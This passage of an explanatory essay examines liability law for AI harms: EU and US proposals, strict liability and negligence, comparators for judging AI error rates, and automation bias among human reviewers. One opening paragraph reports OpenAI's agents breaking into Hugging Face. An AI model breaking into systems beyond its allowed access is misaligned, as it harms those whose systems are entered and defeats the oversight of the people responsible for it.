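It is reasonable to wait for courts to apply the first liability law before passing a second. But the AI Act is a weak substitute for a second law, because it lets regulators fine companies without giving victims a right to compensation.

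In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not use the Product Liability Directive to recover its losses because it is a company. The directive might also not apply because the system was still being tested, and so may not have been placed on the market or put into service. Hugging Face would have to rely on national law or American law. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

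### American proposals

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Product Liability Directive. State law mostly governs liability for defective products, and much of that law comes from court decisions. Several bills would change this, some by making it easier to sue and others by protecting companies that follow certain rules.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, is the American proposal closest to the European approach. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous condition. A business that used someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. States could still give people more protection. The bill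 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed the RISE Act, which would instead protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes their systems make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. In return, developers would have to publish details of how their models work and what their limits are. The professional would remain responsible to the client. Selbst's worry about mistakes that no doctor could catch applies here too, since the patient might then have nobody to sue. This bill has not become law either.

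States have tried both duties of care and safe harbours, which protect a company that takes specified steps:

- **California's SB 1047** would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not include that duty.
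- **Colorado's AI law**, as legislators first passed it in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. It presumed that a company had done so if it followed listed steps, such as assessing the system's impact. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.
- **Texas's AI law**, which took effect in January 2026, gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The defence applies when the state seeks penalties under that law, not when an injured person sues for negligence.
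- **California's SB 813** would have let private organisations certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection against injury claims. It did not pass in 2025.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore cannot present its software as a separate actor, as Air Canada appeared to do in *Moffatt*. The injured person still has to prove causation and fault or a defect.

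Congress could pre-empt many of these laws, meaning that federal law would displace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump returned to the idea in December 2025 with an executive order directing officials to challenge some state AI laws in court and recommend a single national framework to Congress. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself.

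The scope of any pre-emption would affect whether injured people could still sue. A law that stopped states from licensing AI models might still allow ordinary negligence claims. A broader law could remove those claims without providing a federal replacement, much as Medicare law displaced most of the claims against UnitedHealth.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, is trying to guide courts without waiting for legislators. Its influential *Restatements* summarise the law made by judges, and one of them is the source of the three kinds of product defect that American courts recognise. In October 2024 the institute began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. The project will produce *Principles*, which recommend what the law should be, because courts have decided too few AI cases for a *Restatement* to summarise.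 The institute has not yet approved a final text, and courts will not have to follow it.

### Whether strict liability avoids the question of reasonableness

If Anna's case were a negligence claim, the manufacturer could argue that it had tested the update for a year on 5,000 patients and that no reasonable company would have done more. The directive imposes strict liability, so the quality of the testing is not a defence. The manufacturer must pay because the pump gave the same dose twice and the manufacturer controlled the software.

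Other mistakes are harder to call defects. Suppose 100,000 people use a pump whose software sometimes misjudges a dose. Older pumps caused 50 serious overdoses a year among the same number of people, and this one causes 10. Four of the 10 come from a programming error that an engineer could fix in a week. The other six come from small errors in the glucose sensor that nobody knows how to remove without making the pump far more expensive.

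A court would probably find the programming error to be a defect, even though the new pump is much safer overall. For the other six overdoses, the court would have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect. It could hardly do that without considering what a safer design would cost and how many injuries that design would prevent. The Hand formula uses the same quantities, and American courts consider them openly under the risk-utility test.

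The directive also does not specify what a product should be compared with. A court could compare the pump with older pumps, with rival products, or with a careful patient who calculates each dose herself. This pump might pass the first comparison and fail the others.

In these harder cases, strict liability makes reasonableness part of the definition of "defect". The court asks how safe the product should have been instead of how carefully the company behaved. This still helps injured people, because they can test the product's performance without reconstructing years of the company's decisions. Companies also have less reason to avoid looking for risks in the hope of pleading ignorance later.

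Victims still need negligence law when the product is not defective. For example, a developer might let criminals steal a powerful model, or sell one that works perfectly to a customer it knows to be dangerous. The directive leaves national negligence law in place, so a victim can argue that the developer should have been more careful.

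## Whether the two standards can be applied consistently

A court that has to decide whether an insulin pump was safe enough must first decide what to compare it with. Negligence law and the rules on weapons raise the same problem. Critics of both argue that phrases such as "reasonable care" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" let decision-makers reach whatever result they like. Applying a standard consistently could mean any of the following:

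- People who do the same thing in the same circumstances get the same result.
- The people a standard binds can predict what it requires before they act.
- Different judges, juries or military reviewers reach the same conclusion on the same facts.

A standard can pass one of these tests and fail another. A judge with unusual but settled views might decide similar cases the same way, and local lawyers might learn to predict her decisions, while the judge in the next courtroom decides such cases the opposite way. A standard can also pass all three tests and still be unjust, as a rule that nobody is ever liable for a mistake by software would be.

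### The case against open-ended standards

The most common complaint is vagueness. Montana lost its "reasonable and proper" speed limit for this reason, and the standard applied in a negligence trial can be similarly vague. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that whether a harm was foreseeable can depend on how generally a court describes it. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure him. A jury will probably find that the company could foresee dangerous household advice, but it may not if asked about that particular recipe. Lior wants courts to use the general description, because companies release these systems knowing that they sometimes behave in unintended ways. But the leading American summary of tort law leaves the choice to "judgment and common sense", so two juries can choose different descriptions and reach different verdicts.

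Hindsight is another problem. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for extra precautions against a flood. They told others that the city had not taken the precautions and a flood had happened, then asked whether the city had been negligent. About three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most of the second group found the city negligent for not taking them.

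*Better Than Whom?*, from the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that hindsight is especially unfair to the makers of driverless cars, who have to turn "reasonable" driving into instructions before any crash. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin writes that engineers can usually reconstruct how a bolt sheared but often cannot explain why a neural network failed. A court may then have little evidence beyond the outcome. Test records reduce this problem, because they show what a company knew before the accident.

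A further weakness of the Pentagon's standard is that the department judges itself. Such an organisation may be very consistent because its reviewers share the same training and interests, and it could pass all three tests by always deciding that it had done nothing wrong.

### How standards become more precise

Defenders of standards reply that courts make them more precise by applying them. Lior notes that tort law adapted to factories, cars and the internet without being replaced, and sees no evidence that AI will be different.

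English medical law is a good example of how courts apply a standard of reasonable care when experts disagree. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after doctors gave him no relaxant drugs and did not restrain him. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that judges can reject an expert opinion that has no logical basis.

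The legal test for doctors is still only what is "reasonable", but they can now often find out what that requires by looking up an official clinical guideline. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor who follows such guidelines usually has strong evidence of reasonable care, and one who departs from them needs to explain why.

Selbst doubts that the law will adapt to AI as easily. Courts learn what careful use of a tool looks like by seeing many cases, but companies keep their systems secret, and the right way to use a system varies by setting. The technology also changes so quickly that a company may replace a model before the first lawsuit about it ends. Settlements slow the process further. Uber, Cruise and Character Technologies all settled before a court could decide whether they had been careless.

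Military standards have even fewer past decisions to guide their application. The Pentagon does not routinely publish its decisions about individual weapons, and the *Galić* judgment, which described the reasonable commander, concerned shelling and sniping. An officer who wants to know how long a drone may search a valley will therefore find almost no decisions on the question.

### Industry custom and technical standards

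In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing barges of coal up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed a forecast that persuaded other tugs to take shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the formula in *Carroll Towing*, held that this custom did not excuse the owners. Industry practice is often a good guide to reasonable care, but Hand wrote that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must have the last word.

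The decision stops an industry from setting itself a low standard. It also makes the law harder to predict, because a company that does what its competitors do may still be negligent. The tug owners had little excuse, since a radio was cheap and plainly useful, but an AI company is in a harder position when nobody yet knows which precautions work.

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported American decisions to see how courts use written technical standards. Compliance with a standard almost never settled a case, and non-compliance was rarely enough by itself. Courts asked what a party was using the standard to prove, whether the standard applied to the defendant and the risk in question, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. The parties often argued about whether the jury should see the standard.

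The survey covered fairly few cases, but its results are discouraging for companies that hope an AI standard will protect them. Technical standards usually come late in a technology's development, after engineers have learned from accidents, but committees are writing AI standards before anyone has much of that experience. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect courts to treat these standards as evidence, for example of which precautions were feasible, rather than as a safe harbour.

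Regulators can give more weight to a standard than courts do. Under the EU's AI Act, they must presume that a system that meets the official European standards also meets the legal requirements those standards cover. That helps a company worried about fines, but it does not determine whether the company would win a negligence case.

### When failing to use AI is careless

In *T.J. Hooper*, the owners were at fault for not using a new technology. English lawyers have now applied similar reasoning to AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a legal statement written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The taskforce scheduled the statement's release for 7 July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

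The taskforce concluded that existing English law can resolve most disputes about AI, and that professionals can be negligent if they fail to use it. The test is whether a reasonable colleague of similar seniority in the same field ought to have used it in the same situation, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the taskforce's examples:

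- a radiologist who does without a system that is extremely good at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost
- an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could ever review
- a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider AI for searching a huge number of documents.

These are easy cases, because the tool is very good or the job is impossible without it. The law firm Cripps thinks a professional is unlikely to be negligent simply because an AI tool existed and went unused. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement does not bind judges, though Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects results to depend heavily on the facts.

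Berz would limit the duty to use a system that is more accurate on average. In her view, the duty arises only if the relevant institutions have endorsed the system and doctors know enough about it to judge when to rely on it. A doctor could hardly introduce one alone, because the National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI and regards 20 of them as legally necessary. The outcome of Berz's test is easier to predict, since a doctor can find out whether the hospital has approved a tool. But the test could let a health service that is slow to adopt AI set its own standard, which Hand refused to let the tug owners do.

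The taskforce also stated that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. This may conflict with the duty to use AI if a radiologist needs the system to find patterns she cannot see. Htin argues that the burden of checking is then practically infinite, so the Hand formula is of no use. That is true of the subtlest findings, but the radiologist can still notice if the software has missed a large tumour.

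### Choosing a comparator

Many disputes about reasonable care are about what to compare the automated system with. In *Artificial intelligence and lawyers' negligence*, Flenley (2026) asks whether courts should hold legal work by an AI agent to the standard of a competent human solicitor or another standard. British law already compares self-driving cars with careful and competent human drivers. A court could instead examine the company behind the system. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, when a chatbot makes a false statement, the taskforce suggests looking for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than in the output itself.

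Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, argues that the law discourages safer machines because a supplier is strictly liable for accidents for which a human driver would be liable only if careless. He proposes that if a supplier can show that its system is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge what the system did under a negligence standard. The supplier would still pay damages if the system's conduct was negligent.

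Abbott's second, more radical proposal is to judge people by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to use. In his example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of someone driving at 40 miles an hour. A driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 88 feet before braking, and might well hit the child. If an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet, Abbott would hold the driver liable. He makes exceptions if no automated system existed, if the driver could not get or afford one, or if there was an overriding reason for a human to drive.

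Holding drivers to a computer's standard seems harsh, but courts already refuse to lower the standard for drivers with slow reflexes, and Abbott argues that everyone is slow compared with a computer. His standard could also produce more agreement, because engineers can measure how quickly an automated car stops. It would help drivers less, because they cannot make themselves react like a computer in the moment. Courts would also have to decide which computer to compare drivers with, since the newest software may stop a car sooner than the version most people own.

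Abbott also considered comparing the driver with a reasonable person who uses an automated car. The driver's mistake would then be deciding to drive at all. Abbott preferred his own test. The taskforce consulted an expert group that included him, but its approach to professionals is closer to the alternative.

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025, *Vanderbilt Law Review*) argues that comparing AI with people sets too low a bar, and that many fields have too few algorithms to compare with one another. Diamantis would instead consider an algorithm negligent if its injury rate were higher than the overall rate for all the people and algorithms doing the same task.

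The standard would become stricter as algorithms improved and spread, and it would give companies a reason to release only systems that make people safer overall. It would also leave some victims without compensation. In *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Corporate Crime Reporter asked Diamantis whether a company would owe nothing if its car malfunctioned and killed someone, as long as the car beat the baseline, and he said yes.

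### Two missed fractures

Suppose hospitals use software to find broken bones on X-rays, and no doctor checks the results. Out of 10,000 X-rays that show a break, the software misses 100, while doctors without it would miss 200. Twenty of the software's misses are breaks in children that anyone could see. It misses them because its developer trained it mainly on X-rays of adults. The other 80 are hairline cracks that most doctors would miss too.

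Competing products are better. Fracture software misses 0.8% on average, and the best product misses 0.5%. Doctors still read half of all X-rays, so the combined miss rate for doctors and software is 1.4%.

Two patients sue the company. Leila, who is six, had an obvious break in her arm, and Tom had a hairline crack in his wrist. The table shows how each comparator would affect their claims.

| Comparator | Leila's obvious break | Tom's hairline crack |
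|---|---|---|
| A competent doctor reading the same X-ray | Company liable | Not liable |
| A reasonable company | Liable if reasonable testing would have included enough children | Probably not liable, unless a cheap improvement was available |
| The best available system reading the same X-ray | Almost certainly liable | Liable if that system would have found the crack |
| The average algorithm | Liable, because 1% is worse than 0.8% | Liable for the same reason |
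| The combined rate for people and software | Not liable, because 1% is better than 1.4% | Not liable for the same reason |

The company might therefore have to compensate both patients, one of them or neither, although nobody disputes the facts. Judges who used different comparators would disagree even if each applied the law perfectly. A legislature or a higher court could remove much of this inconsistency by choosing one comparator.

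The combined rate is the easiest comparator to apply if someone collects the data. But it gives an odd result for Leila, because the company could escape liability for missing her broken arm by proving that it was right about nearly everyone else. A doctor who made the same mistake could not use that defense.

It can also change the result when the software has not changed. If doctors read only 10% of X-rays, the combined rate would fall to 0.92%, and the company would become liable to Leila, Tom and everyone else whose break its software missed. The company would become liable as soon as doctors read fewer than one X-ray in six. If software read all of them, some products would always be worse than average, and therefore negligent, however safe they were.

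Selbst's more basic objection is that negligence depends on whether someone should have acted differently on a particular occasion, which an error rate cannot show. He also does not think fewer injuries would make up for victims losing their claims. Suppose half of the doctors' 200 misses were careless, so 100 patients could win compensation. If the software were used and judged against a competent doctor, only the 20 patients with obvious breaks could win. Injuries would fall by half, but successful claims would fall by 80%.

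Selbst is also concerned that averages can hide who gets hurt. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 X-rays are of children, and the software misses 30 of their breaks (the 20 obvious ones and 10 hairline cracks), where doctors would have missed 10. The software would then triple the number of misses for children even though it halves the number overall.

Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* proposes requiring driverless cars to perform far better than humans overall and no worse in any one set of driving conditions. A similar test for X-rays would detect the problem with children. But somebody would have to decide how finely to divide the patients, because if the groups are small enough, almost any system will do worse than doctors in one of them by chance.

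The comparison with a competent doctor suits Leila's claim best because it tests whether this mistake was avoidable. Error rates are more useful for deciding whether a hospital should use the software at all.

### Tests of human reviewers

Another answer to Leila's case is to have a doctor check every result. If the doctor caught the 20 obvious mistakes and changed nothing else, the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.8%. But if she also wrongly overruled the software on one in every 200 of the breaks it had found, she would add about 50 misses, and the error rate would rise to 1.3%, worse than the software alone. Whether a reviewer helps therefore depends on how people behave when they check a machine.

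Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, studied automation bias with Lauren Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, not trained officers, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could make a reviewer more prone to this bias.

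Longer training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and used no real patients, but the researchers assigned the doctors at random, so the bad advice probably caused the difference.

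People and AI can still do better together. Berz describes a 2025 study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in about 2,100 realistic cases. Groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, and groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. But the researchers combined diagnoses that the doctors and models had made separately. The doctors in Pakistan saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so their mistakes were more likely to match the AI's.

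Attention also fades during long periods of supervision. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021. A fault developed in the system that controls engine power, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

Skills can fade too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the fall. If the AI was the cause, using it may make doctors less able to catch its mistakes, even where a hospital relies on them to do so.

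*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. It concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its proposed form of oversight works.

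### How jurors treat people who disagree with AI

A reviewer also has to consider what will happen if she wrongly overrules the software. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave a representative sample of 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The versions varied in whether an AI system recommended standard or unusual care and whether the doctor accepted the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably if they accepted the advice. But when it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit.

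In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to imagine they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. If the AI had missed the bleed too, 50% of participants sided with the patient, but if the AI had found it, 73% did. For lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%.

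Treating these radiologists differently is partly fair, because one of them ignored a correct warning. But a warning means less if the software gives hundreds of false ones. In the brain bleed scenario, participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when they learned how often the software raised false alarms. Real jurors hear from experts and discuss the case with one another, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. Both experiments still suggest that a doctor who fears a lawsuit will be reluctant to overrule the software, even though the law may require her to be there for that purpose.

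### What a duty to involve a human could require

A law that only requires a human reviewer may therefore achieve little. The experiments suggest making the duty more specific. Reviewers could record their own answer before they see the machine's, which would keep the two judgments separate. Htin similarly suggests that judges who use software to assess an offender's risk should write down their reasoning before seeing the score, then explain any large difference. Recording a judgment first takes time, so it suits a bail hearing or a planned airstrike better than a missile defence system.

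Htin would also require organisations to train operators on what to do when the system fails, and would treat not doing so as negligence. This puts the duty on the organisation, which designs the job, rather than on the operator, who is least able to change it.

Organisations could also measure whether the review works. A hospital could mix 100 X-rays that the software is known to have misread into a reviewer's normal work. If she catches 90% of those she sees in the morning but only 40% of those she sees at the end of a long shift, the hospital has good reason to shorten the shift. An army could test its analysts in the same way by adding names it knows are wrong to a practice list of targets. The results would show whether a 20-second check catches any errors, and two inspectors who disagreed about the word "meaningful" could at least look at the same figures.

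These tests would still require judgment. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers may be more careful if they know they are being tested. Somebody would also have to choose the pass mark, and one that is sensible for a fracture clinic might be impossible for a Patriot crew to meet with a minute to decide.
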